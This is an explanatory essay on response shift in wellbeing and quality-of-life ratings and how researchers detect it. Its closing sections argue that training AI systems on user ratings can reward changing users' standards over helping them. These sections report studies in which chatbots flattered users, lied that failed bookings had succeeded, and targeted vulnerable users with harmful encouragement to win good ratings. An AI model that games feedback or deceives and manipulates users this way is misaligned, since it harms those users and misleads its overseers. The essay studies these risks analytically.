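Other methods ask people to rate something that has not changed, which avoids relying on memory. An anchoring vignette is a fixed description of an imaginary person. Respondents rate that person's life on the same scale as their own. Suppose a man rates his own life at 5 in January and 7 in April, and rates the life of the woman in the vignette at 4 in January and 6 in April. Her life is the same in both months, so the researcher concludes that his scale has moved by two points and that his own life has not improved.

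Economists use vignettes to correct for recalibration, but Sawatzky and colleagues list a change in vignette ratings as a sign of reprioritization. Either can cause such a change. If the vignette describes a woman who cannot walk far but has close friends, the man may rate her life higher because he now rates more generously or because friendship now matters more to him. A researcher with several vignettes could try to tell these apart by checking which ratings changed. Recalibration should raise all of them, and reprioritization only those in which the imaginary person has good friends.

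The method requires people to use the scale the same way for the imaginary person as for themselves, and to picture the same person each time. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that the economist Angus Deaton doubted that people do either. They may fail to imagine a situation very different from their own, or may fill in missing details from their own lives. Deaton proposed testing whether people give the same rating to their own life and to a vignette that describes someone in exactly their situation.

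These problems are worse when researchers compare ratings over time. A patient who has been through depression will picture the depressed woman in a vignette more accurately than before, so his new rating of her life will reflect what he has learned as well as any change in his scale. Vignettes also miss recalibration that people apply only to their own condition, as the patients with lung disease may have done.

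### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues tried to solve some of these problems with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Half were vignettes. For the other half, which were visual, people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line or the size of a region on an imaginary continent. In the main sample, 3,358 Americans recruited online answered nine questions of each type along with questions about their wellbeing.

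The researchers use two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher, to describe how each person uses the scale. If the average person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70, someone who rates them at 40, 60 and 80 has a higher shifter, and someone who rates them at 20, 50 and 80 has a higher stretcher. These numbers correspond to the two ways a scale can change in the reporting equation, but here they describe differences between people.

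People who rated the circles and lines higher also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may capture more of how people use a wellbeing scale, or people may be drawing on their own lives when they rate them. Benjamin and colleagues had told people to imagine that everything else in their lives was the same. When the researchers left out this instruction in a second survey, the correlations hardly changed, which suggests that people supply missing details from their own lives either way.

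Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in how people use scales are general, meaning that they affect every kind of question. Like Oswald, they used height to partly check the correction against reality. After correction, people's ratings of their own height on the 0 to 100 scale agreed better with their height in ordinary units. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

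The most relevant result for response shift comes from 2,472 people who answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 89% of the variation between people in the stretcher persisted, but only 55% of the variation in the shifter. So people's general tendency to give high or low ratings can change within two months, without any illness or treatment. Comparing a person's ratings over time removes only the part of this tendency that stays the same.

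Visual questions require only that people see the same circle and that they use a scale for darkness somewhat as they use one for wellbeing. But these questions can detect only general recalibration. Someone who comes to expect less from life has no reason to see circles differently, so steady answers about circles cannot show that her standard for a good life is unchanged. The questions also cannot detect reprioritization or reconceptualization. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that questions closer to life satisfaction would catch more of the relevant differences but are more open to bias.

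### Describing the ends of the scale

Researchers can also ask people what they mean by the top and bottom of the scale. In one method that Sawatzky and colleagues describe, people write down the best and worst lives they can imagine and then rate their own life between the two. At the second survey, they do this again and also place their old descriptions on the new scale. That scale extends beyond the new best and worst lives in case an old description falls outside them.

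Suppose a woman rates her life at 5 out of 10 in January and 7 in April. In April, she also places her January idea of the best life at 8 on her new scale and leaves the worst at 0. Her January rating was halfway between the worst and best lives, so it becomes a 4 on the new scale. She has gained three points, but her original ratings show a gain of only two because her standard became stricter.

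She does not have to remember how she felt, which is an advantage over the then-test. But the researcher must assume that the steps between the ends are equal and that a few written sentences captured what she had in mind. The calculation also assumes that her idea of the best life can only move up or down. If she described a successful career in January and a close family in April, her low placement of the career shows that her values have changed, but the method would record this as recalibration. Prati and Senik make a similar point about new parents, for whom the best possible life may consist of different things than before.

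A quicker method is to ask people whether the ends of their scale have moved. When Prati and Senik asked Americans to compare their present idea of the best possible life with their idea five years earlier, 42% thought it was higher now, 20% thought it was lower and 38% saw no change. For the worst possible life, 51% saw no change. These answers show the direction of a shift but not its size, and they again depend on memory. Other researchers repeatedly ask patients how they would like their quality of life to be, and treat a change in this ideal as recalibration. But a patient's hopes can change without changing how she rates her present life.

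### Letting people choose and weight their own areas of life

Most questionnaires fix which parts of life count. Individualized measures let respondents choose, which makes them suited to detecting reprioritization and reconceptualization. With the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, patients name the five areas that matter most to their quality of life, rate how each is going and divide 100 points among them by importance. The patient's score is the sum of the ratings, each weighted by its share of the points.

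According to Sawatzky and colleagues, when patients do this twice, researchers read a change in the weights as reprioritization and a change in the areas as reconceptualization. The man who took up reading when chemotherapy kept him from gardening might replace gardening with reading or move points between them. The measure cannot detect recalibration by itself, because it doesn't show whether a 7 for family life still means what it did the first time. The denture study therefore combined an individualized measure with the then-test.

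The main weakness is that people may name different areas for reasons unrelated to their values. Their answers can depend on the previous question or on that morning's events. A patient who first names "family" and later "my daughter" may mean the same thing. A man who retires will probably stop naming work, but this may show only that his life has changed. Even when the shift is real, the two overall scores cover different areas, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

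With a similar measure, the Patient-Generated Index, patients distribute 12 tokens among the areas they have named, giving more to those most in need of improvement. These weights are harder to interpret, because a patient whose pain has eased may move tokens from pain to sleep even though freedom from pain matters to her as much as ever. A researcher could mistake the success of her treatment for reprioritization. Asking people directly how important each area is avoids this problem, but it assumes that they know what influences their overall ratings.

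### Appraisal questionnaires and interviews

Appraisal questionnaires ask people how they arrived at their ratings, including what quality of life means to them, which experiences they thought of and what they compared those experiences with. Researchers then test whether changes in appraisal explain the part of a rating that health and other known influences do not, following Rapkin and Schwartz's definition of response shift.

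These questionnaires cover the widest range of changes, since a patient might report a new comparison, a new priority or a new idea of what quality of life includes. However, Sawatzky and colleagues note that the final analysis yields a single response shift effect without identifying its type.

Researchers also disagree about what a positive result means. Rapkin and Schwartz define response shift as the change in appraisal itself, while Vanier and colleagues regard that change as one possible cause. The extra questions work only if patients can report their own thinking, but many people choose a number within seconds and may make up a reason only when asked.

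Long interviews can probe such answers further than a questionnaire can. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used them in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* to examine how people choose a number to rate their satisfaction with life. They wanted to check three assumptions that statistical work usually makes: that the steps of the scale are equal, that different people use it alike and that each person uses it the same way over time. Interviews can reveal a changed standard that the fixed questions in a survey don't cover, but they take too long for most large surveys and don't produce a number that researchers can subtract from a score.

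## Detecting response shift with statistical models

In most patient studies, people fill in an ordinary questionnaire before and after treatment, without rating the past again or judging an imaginary person. Researchers can still look for response shift in such data if the questionnaire has several items. If pain, nausea and fatigue all reflect a patient's physical health, her answers about them should change roughly together. If one answer changes differently from the others, it may no longer mean what it did before. This is a test of measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire relates to what it measures in the same way each time.

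### The measurement equation

The most common method, structural equation modeling, divides each answer into parts:

answer = intercept + loading × latent score + error

The latent score is whatever the items have in common, such as physical health. The loading is how much the answer rises when the latent score rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose latent score is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer.

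In 2005 Oort matched changes in this equation to the three kinds of response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) illustrates his method with imaginary cancer patients who answer nine items before and after chemotherapy. If the intercept for nausea falls, patients in the same physical health now report less nausea, which Oort reads as recalibration. If the loading of anxiety on mental health grows, he reads it as reprioritization. He treats a loading that appears or vanishes as reconceptualization. An item about relations at work might begin to load on physical health as well as social health, because patients now connect work with their physical functioning.

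Suppose three items ask about pain, nausea and fatigue, higher answers mean better health, and each item has a loading of 0.8. After treatment, the average answers about nausea and fatigue have each risen by 0.4. A latent gain of 0.5 would explain this, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same gain would also raise the average pain answer by 0.4, but it has risen by 0.7. The researcher attributes the remaining 0.3 to a change in the pain item's intercept and reports that patients have recalibrated their pain ratings.

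A larger loading could also produce the 0.7. If the average latent score was 0 before treatment, a new loading of 1.4 would give 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Researchers can distinguish this from a changed intercept, which moves everyone's answer by the same amount, because a larger loading also makes the pain answers vary more closely with the other two.

The extra 0.3 shows only that pain improved more than expected from the other items. Patients may have become used to pain and now rate it more mildly. But if their doctors gave them painkillers, which do nothing for nausea or tiredness, their new ratings are accurate. Verdam and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They advise researchers to use their knowledge of the treatment and, where possible, to add measures of coping or appraisal to the model.

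Reading a loading as a priority is also questionable. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* explains that Oort's procedure requires reflective items, whose answers reflect a common underlying state. The crash patient described earlier built her overall rating from mobility and relationships, which need not rise and fall together. A larger loading means that an item follows the latent score more closely across a group of patients, not necessarily that any of them care more about what the item measures.

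### From a fully constrained model to freed parameters

Oort's procedure has four steps. Researchers first find a model that fits the answers well at both times. Then they force every loading and intercept to be equal at the two times and test whether the fit becomes significantly worse. If it does, they free whichever of these parameters improves the fit most, and repeat until freeing another no longer helps. Finally, they compare the average latent scores at the two times, with the detected shifts left in the model, and treat the difference as true change.

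*Response shift after coronary revascularization* applies these steps to patients who had procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Forcing the parameters to be equal imposed 14 restrictions and made the fit significantly worse (p = 0.027). The researchers then freed two parameters, and the model fitted about as well as the unrestricted one. Limits on daily activities had come to count more towards physical health (d = 0.12), and patients gave lower ratings of their energy for the same underlying health (d = −0.14). Both effects are small, and neither p-value (0.014 and 0.013) would pass a strict correction for 14 tests, which requires a value below about 0.004.

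The search also involves judgment. Freeing the intercept for family relations may improve the fit just as much as freeing the one for friendships, and freeing either may make the other unnecessary. Verdam and colleagues advise choosing the more plausible shift and trying several orders to see which shifts keep reappearing, and they accept that researchers may decide differently. The advice is sensible, but researchers' expectations about patients can then influence which shifts they report.

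Some researchers work in the opposite direction. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* starts with the parameters free, then makes the loadings equal over time, and then the thresholds, which replace intercepts when people choose among a few ordered answers. A worse fit after the loadings are made equal suggests reprioritization, and a worse fit after the thresholds are made equal suggests recalibration.

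### A shift common to all items

These models compare items with one another, so they cannot detect a shift that moves all the items together. Three invented cases show the problem, again with loadings of 0.8:

| What really happened | Rise in pain, nausea and fatigue answers | What the model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Health improved by 0.5, and patients rated pain more generously by 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 | A gain of 0.5 and recalibration of pain |
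| Health stayed the same, and patients rated everything more generously by 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | A gain of 0.5 and no response shift |
| Health stayed the same, and patients rated nausea and fatigue more generously by 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 | A gain of 0.5 and stricter ratings of pain |

In the second case, the patients' health has not improved, but the model fits perfectly and estimates a moderate gain. In the third, the model attributes response shift to the only item whose meaning stayed the same, because one changed intercept is a simpler explanation than two. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* therefore lists as an assumption that response shift affects only a minority of items. The data cannot confirm this assumption, since a general change of standard and a real improvement produce the same answers.

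Such general changes are plausible. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's overall tendency to give high or low ratings can change within two months. The problem is probably worst for questionnaires whose items all ask much the same thing. Someone who has come to expect less from life could agree more strongly with all five statements in the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Anderson and colleagues suggest for evaluating chatbots. The models can miss such changes, which is also a reason not to be too reassured by how rarely they detect response shift (7.7% of tests in the 2023 review by Sawatzky and colleagues).

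### Psychiatric outpatients in the Netherlands

In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* (2019), Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues used this kind of model on data from 206 psychiatric outpatients, most of whom had depression or anxiety. The patients received medication, psychotherapy (mainly cognitive behavioral therapy) or both, and there was no control group. Patients answered 37 items about their symptoms twice, an average of about 19 weeks apart. The items formed seven subscales, including mood, anxiety and physical complaints.

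Patients' total symptom score fell from 66.7 to 57.3 (d = 0.45). Carlier and colleagues found no recalibration, but they did find reprioritization in one item about physical complaints and one about cognitive problems, both of which loaded more strongly after treatment. They suggest these problems may have mattered more to patients who had gone back to work.

Carlier and colleagues also found reconceptualization in three mood items, about thinking of death or suicide, not wanting to live, and feeling hopeless. The loadings of these items were close to zero before treatment and between −0.35 and −0.50 afterwards. The researchers conclude that patients had come to see suicidal thoughts as separate from depression. But taken literally, the negative loadings mean that patients who scored worse on the other mood items reported fewer suicidal thoughts. This is strange, and may point to a fault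 in the model or the data rather than a change in how patients understood depression.

The model fit poorly. On one common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95, it scored 0.87 before treatment and 0.92 after. The mood subscale scored only 0.78 in an analysis of the two occasions together. Oort's first step requires a model that fits well, because researchers judge every later change against it.

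Adjusting for response shift made little difference to the size of the improvement. For six of the seven subscales, d changed by no more than 0.02. For aggression it rose from 0.14 to 0.25, although the tests had found no shift in that subscale. However, the study could not detect a shift that affected all symptoms alike. If therapy had taught patients to judge all their symptoms less harshly, their lower scores would have appeared in the model as recovery.

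A control group can help show whether treatment caused the shifts a model detects. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* uses three randomized trials for this purpose. When the researchers found a changed parameter, they tested whether it had changed in the treated group, the control group or both.

### Item response models

Many questionnaires offer only a few ordered answers, such as "not at all", "not very often", "quite often" and "very often". Item response models describe how likely a person is to choose each one. In the version that Dubuy, Blanchin and colleagues (2026), in *Rasch models to assess the impact of lack of measurement invariance*, used to study cancer patients, the odds of choosing an answer rather than the one just below it are

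exp(θ − δ)

where θ is the person's latent score, such as their anxiety, and δ is the threshold between the two answers. When θ equals δ, the two answers are equally likely. Recalibration is a change in the thresholds.

Dubuy and colleagues followed 336 people with breast cancer and 110 with melanoma from one month to six months after diagnosis. One anxiety item was about a frightened feeling "as if something awful is about to happen". Its thresholds rose by 0.56 over that period, so the odds of an equally anxious patient choosing the higher of two neighboring answers fell to 57% (exp(−0.56)) of their earlier value. The researchers suggest the thresholds rose because, for some patients, the awful thing, cancer, had already happened.

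The adjustment changed their results for depression more. Without it, depression among the breast cancer patients seemed to rise by a statistically significant 0.34 on the model's scale, but with it the rise was 0.003. The difference came from two of the seven items, one about feeling slowed down and the other about still enjoying the things one used to enjoy. Patients gave worse answers to both than their answers to the other five items predicted.

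Dubuy and colleagues note that fatigue from cancer and its treatment could explain this. If so, a patient who said she felt slowed down was reporting accurately, and her standard had not changed. The adjustment would still be useful because it keeps fatigue from being counted as depression, but the effect it removed would not be recalibration.

Item response models show which answers have shifted and can test whether two groups of patients shifted differently. Dubuy and colleagues report that, in simulations, their version detected recalibration better than structural equation models did and produced fewer false positives. However, it detects only recalibration. More flexible versions also estimate how sharply each item distinguishes people with different latent scores, and researchers interpret a change in this as reprioritization.

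The models still cannot estimate the change in the latent score if researchers let the thresholds of every item change, so Dubuy and colleagues set the latent change to zero in that case. *How to Investigate the Effects of Groups on Changes* (Hammas, Sébille and colleagues, 2020) describes how the search frees one item at a time and stops when only one stable item is left. In the paper's example, 293 patients from the same French project answered four questions about their emotions. A year after diagnosis, patients in the same emotional state reported more irritability but less worry. The estimate of their emotional change therefore depended on the other two questions, about feeling tense and depressed.

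### Regression trees and residuals

Other methods compare a patient's score with outside information. A regression tree repeatedly splits patients into groups that are as alike as possible, for instance by whether their disease worsened and then by how well they can walk. If the patients in one group have become sicker but report better quality of life, researchers infer recalibration. They infer reprioritization if the parts of life that best predict the overall rating change in order of importance. A random forest averages many such trees, so the ordering depends less on a single set of splits.

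Because a tree uses a clinical measure, it could in principle reveal a shift that affects every item. But it treats the clinical measure as free of error, and it can find patterns that are due to chance. It also cannot distinguish recalibration from real adaptation. An example of real adaptation is a patient whose disease has progressed but who may report a better life because she has made peace with her family.

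With residual methods, researchers predict each patient's score from their health and other characteristics, then subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. They measure residuals at three or more times and group patients whose residuals change in similar ways. This can reveal that some patients became stricter in their ratings while others became more generous, which an average would hide. As with Rapkin and Schwartz's definition, the residuals also include the effects of anything the researchers failed to measure. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* gives cognitive impairment as an example of something other than response shift that could make residuals fluctuate.

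### What a single question rules out

With only one item, researchers cannot use Oort's method at all. If the average answer rises by 0.7, then

0.7 = change in intercept + 0.8 × latent gain

and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. As *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* puts it, the search for response shift is applicable "only with two or more variables". That excludes the 0 to 10 life satisfaction question in national surveys, as well as Kuaishou's question about whether a user is satisfied with a video. Carlier and colleagues regard the then-test as the suitable method for single items, but companies and statistics offices rarely collect one.

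### Harrison's test with life events

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses life events instead of other items to look for a changed scale in a single question. Losing a job presumably hurts about as much now as it did thirty years ago. If it lowers people's ratings by less than it used to, each step on their scale may now represent a larger change in wellbeing.

In Prati and Senik's reporting equation, (h − k)/d, a movement of the whole scale, k, cancels out when a researcher subtracts one rating from another. What remains is

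effect on ratings = true effect/d

If unemployment lowers latent satisfaction by 0.6 points and the scale has stretched by a factor of 1.5, ratings fall by only 0.4.

Harrison used about 650,000 observations from a German panel survey that asked people every year from 1991 to 2022 to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. From 13 candidate events, Harrison chose five that had data from the beginning and a clear effect for almost the whole period: unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, Harrison compared the change in people's ratings from the year before with the change among people who could have had the same experience but did not. The main analysis allowed the effects to vary with age and with how common the event was.

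The effect of unemployment shrank from about −0.6 points to −0.3. The effect of moving in with a partner also shrank, and there was weaker evidence of the same trend for new relationships. The effects of separation and bereavement showed no clear change. Harrison then expressed each effect as a share of its size in 1991–95 and averaged the five, giving more weight to more precise estimates. The average fell by about 35%.

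Harrison interprets this as a stretching of the scale. If effects are 0.65 times their former size, each point now represents 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as much satisfaction as before. The recent German average of about 7.4 would then be about 11 on the scale as people used it in the early 1990s, so Germans would have become much more satisfied even though their ratings barely changed.

### Rival explanations for the shrinking effects

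Chance could account for part of the result. A stretched scale should shrink all five effects in the same proportion, but only three shrank. The estimate for bereavement grew by 17%, though the true change could be anything from a 37% fall to a 72% rise. In the main analysis, the three events that shrank made up 78% of the weight in the average, and two of them, new relationships and moving in together, are closely related. But an unweighted average showed a broadly similar decline, and so did an analysis that combined all the good events and all the bad ones. The fall was only about 20% when Harrison left out people who had already been through an event.

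The events may also matter less than they used to. Moving in together could be less of a milestone than it was in 1991, and losing a job could carry less stigma. These explanations fit the uneven pattern better than a stretched scale does. Harrison partly allowed for them by controlling for the local unemployment rate and the share of people who were single, and argues that other explanations, such as better access to counseling, seem ad hoc. But different events can come to matter less for different reasons, so the lack of a single alternative theory is not strong evidence that the scale changed.

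The results for income fit poorly with the usual account of rescaling, in which growing wealth raises people's idea of the best possible life. If that had stretched the scale, controlling for income should have removed much of the decline in the effects, but they shrank as much as they did without the control, or slightly more. Harrison accepts that if the scale did stretch, rising material aspirations were probably not the cause.

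Even if the scale did stretch by half, the estimate of about 11 is correct only if the bottom of the scale stayed in place. Like the questionnaire models, Harrison's method cannot detect a movement that affects every answer equally. If the bottom of the scale also moved down by about four points, Germans would be no more satisfied than they were in the early 1990s.

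## How training on user reports can reward changing the user's standard

Training an AI system on users' ratings rewards it for a higher score, whether that reflects a better life or a lower standard. If the system also influences the people who give the ratings, training may favor behavior that lowers their standards over behavior that helps them. This conclusion depends on four premises:

- Developers select the system's behavior by the reports that users give after using it.
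- The system's behavior can change a user's reporting function.
- Changing the reporting function is sometimes easier than improving the user's life.
- Training looks far enough ahead to credit the system with the higher reports that follow.

There is good evidence that developers use user reports to select AI systems, but much less evidence that an AI system can change what its users mean by those reports.

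### Three policies and one score

The simplest case of Prati and Senik's reporting equation, in which the scale moves without stretching, is

report = h − k

where h is the user's latent wellbeing and k is how far her standard has risen. Suppose a user starts with h at 6 and k at 0, so she reports 6. A developer then tries three policies, or ways for an assistant to behave. Policy A helps her sleep a little better. Policy B changes nothing in her life but persuades her to expect less from it. Policy C helps her leave a job she hates for one she loves, and she now sees how good a working life can be and judges her own more strictly.

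| Policy | Wellbeing (h) | Change in standard (k) | Report (h − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| C | 7.5 | +2 | 5.5 |

A developer who trains on the reports ends up with policy B, the only one of the three that doesn't help the user. Ranking the policies by her reports reverses their order by wellbeing. Policy C, which helps her most, scores below having no assistant, so training would treat it as harmful. This second error is easy to overlook because it involves no manipulation. It can happen whenever real help raises people's expectations.

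Policy B scores higher than policy A because it lowers her standard by 1 point, while policy A improves her wellbeing by only 0.5 points. If policy B lowered her standard by only 0.4 points, she would report 6.4 and policy A would score higher.

The example also assumes that her standard doesn't affect how she feels. If expecting less made her feel better, as in the reference point shift Fabian describes, policy B might raise h to 6.6 and be better for her than policy A.

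### Selection without intent

Training can reward lowering a user's standard even if the system has no intention of doing so and no concept of a standard. Suppose a model starts by following each of the three policies a third of the time. Each round of training multiplies a policy's share by e raised to the power of its average report, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

Policy B's share grows from 33% to 55% after one round and 71% after two, while policy C's share falls to 12% and then 4%. Average wellbeing falls from 6.67 to 6.35 and then 6.18, but the developer would see steady progress because the average report rises from 6.33 to 6.65 and then 6.82.

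*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, a reward model learns to score answers by training on people's comparisons of them, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. The paper shows that RLHF increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model already gives. By the same reasoning, replies that lower users' standards would become more common if users tended to report high wellbeing after receiving them.

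Training can also reinforce habits that developers might not think to look for. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn Love Reactions from its users. Messages with phrases like "bye, sending love!" had often received these reactions, so the chatbot could learn to say goodbye more often without understanding why people respond warmly to it. When the developers gave the reactions a large weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it repeatedly.

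### Ratings as a training signal

The video platforms described earlier already use predicted survey answers to help choose what to show. OpenAI has also used ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and had to start rolling it back three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

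OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

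User feedback shaped the update and also influenced the decision to release it. A small number of users tried it before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response.

The episode is strong evidence that developers select on user reports and that doing so can go wrong. It is not evidence of response shift, because users give a thumbs-up to a single reply and may like flattery without any change in their standards.

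Some developers have become more cautious about training on user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes successive versions of a commercial chatbot, reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore learns to score flattery highly. Its predictions can also reflect the user's mood earlier in the conversation instead of the quality of the latest reply. After a failed experiment, the engineers stopped using the predictions as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. User reports therefore still influence which replies are selected, but less strongly.

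The premise fails if developers use reports only to study a system and never to train it or choose between versions. They could also replace users' ratings with those of an automated judge, whose standard the chatbot cannot change by talking to the user. But the judge may be biased too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found in an experiment that training made a model more agreeable when the judge's instructions equated being supportive with validating users, deferring to them or avoiding conflict. Developers who reward replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, as Anderson and colleagues propose, would need to check for this bias.

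### How a chatbot might change each part of a rating

People's ratings of their lives can change within minutes, as in the memory experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe. Therapy and gratitude exercises aim to change how people judge their lives, and a chatbot can ask the same questions and suggest the same exercises. An AI system could therefore plausibly cause response shift, but this does not show that any system has done so to a degree that matters.

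The three routes below are hypotheses. Suppose a user rates her work at 4 and her friendships at 8, gives them equal weight, and so rates her life at 6.

- **Recalibration.** When she complains about work, the assistant mentions people who have it worse, or reminds her of her own worst year. After some months she compares her life with these cases and rates it at 7.
- **Reprioritization.** Conversations about her friends tend to end with better ratings, so training leads the assistant to bring them up more often. Friendship comes to make up 75% of how she judges her life, and her rating rises to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.
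- **Reconceptualization.** The assistant often talks about how important it is to feel understood. She begins to count this as a third part of a good life and rates it at 9, since the assistant is always there to listen. The average of 4, 8 and 9 is 7.

Her job and her friendships are the same in all three cases. A good therapist might encourage any of these changes on purpose, and the user might benefit from them. But training would reward the assistant for them whether or not they helped her.

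This premise could fail in several ways. If Plant is right that only extreme experiences make people change their scale, chatting with an assistant will rarely do so. A changed standard might also fade before the next survey. Or the same behavior might make some users stricter and others more generous, as knee surgery may have done. The average report would then hardly move, unless the system could learn which users respond in which way.

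### When changing the answer is easier than helping

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes have very small effects on wellbeing, which suggests that real improvements are hard to produce. If an AI system could cause even a quarter of the median recalibration in patient studies, the shift would be larger than the effect of most ranking changes.

Serious illness gives people far more reason to change their standards than an app does, which weakens this comparison. The small effects of the platforms' ranking changes on users' ratings are also some evidence against the worry, because they include any change that came from changed standards. Ranking changes therefore do not seem to cause large shifts in the average user's standards.

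Mental health chatbots are more worrying because users talk to them about how their lives are going. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. The researchers built a model that predicts 39 kinds of user behavior, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or coming back within a few days. They tried several ways of weighting these predictions, each time choosing the reply with the highest weighted total from four candidates, and tested each set of weights on 1,500 conversations with simulated users.

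Rewarding a balanced set of 26 signals raised the predicted chance that a user would return by 1.54 percentage points, and rewarding only the user's agreement raised it by 1.47 points. When only agreement was rewarded, the share of user messages that showed signs of distress fell by 2.9 points. The messages also became 2.4 words shorter on average, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

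Rewarding signs of therapeutic progress had nearly the opposite effect. Users gained more insight and wrote longer messages, but they also expressed more distress, and their predicted chance of returning rose by only 0.58 points. A developer who trained on low distress would have rejected this version, much as the developer in the example rejected policy C. A measure of distress can improve when users say less about their distress, even if the distress itself has not eased. This is not response shift, because the users' words still mean the same thing.

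Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can lead a model to harmful shortcuts of this kind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already gone through safety training, but it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds.

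In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give low ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

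Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on user ratings in a setting that resembled therapy. Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. When the researchers made only 2% of users respond this way and had the rest reward good advice, the chatbot learned to identify the vulnerable 2% from details about their backgrounds. It encouraged those users and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

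The chatbot gamed the simulated users' feedback, but Williams and colleagues did not measure response shift. The users had no wellbeing, and their instructions for rating the chatbot never changed. The study supports the premise that a chatbot trained on ratings will learn an easier way to get good ones than helping, if there is one. It would learn to change users' standards only if that were easy enough to discover during training. The targeting also means that the effects on users who respond in opposite ways would not necessarily cancel out.

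### The training horizon

Training rewards a system for changing a user's standard only if it counts the reports that come afterwards. The optimization horizon is how many steps ahead training adds up the rewards. Suppose a user reports 6.5 every month under policy A. Policy B tells her to expect less, which annoys her at first, so she reports 5.5 in the first month and 7 in every month after that. The totals are equal at 19.5 after three months. After four months policy B is ahead, at 26.5 against 26, so training favors it only if the horizon is at least four months.

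In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) identify three ways a longer horizon can matter. It gives the system time for influence that takes many steps. It can make influence worthwhile even when it lowers reward at first, as in the four-month example. It can also reveal that some influence raises reward at first but lowers it later. Clickbait is an example of the last, because people click on it today but come to trust the recommendations less. A system trained only on the next click will use clickbait, while one trained on months of clicks may learn to avoid it.

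Carroll and colleagues also consider a person who evaluates the system in one of two ways and cannot return to the first once the system has moved them to the second. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average the system could get without it, every optimal policy for a long enough horizon will cause the change. In the example, policy B's long-run average approaches 7 and policy A's is 6.5, so a system optimized over a long enough horizon would choose policy B. The proof does not cover users whose old standards return.

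OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Clickbait might suggest the same remedy, which should help with flattery that users come to see through. It would not help with a lowered standard, because the user's later reports remain high and the harm never appears in the data. Nor would it help policy C, unless the user's standard came back down.

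In practice, the length of the horizon depends on the system. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly, which they attributed to the limits of their method. Even with a short horizon, the chatbot in one of their settings, which they describe as unrealistic, learned to play down the risks of a harmful act in its first reply, because users who went through with it had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the same conversation.

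By 2026, Zhu and colleagues could improve an outcome that was several days away. In simulation, choosing replies by how likely the user was to return produced about half the gain of using a balanced set of signals, so they trained Ash on the balanced set. They then compared it with the existing version for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The new version raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who came back after a week by 2.60. They did not measure whether symptoms improved, because too few people complete symptom questionnaires at that scale. Coming back is also different from rating one's life, but the same method could work for a weekly wellbeing survey if early signs in a conversation predicted the answers.

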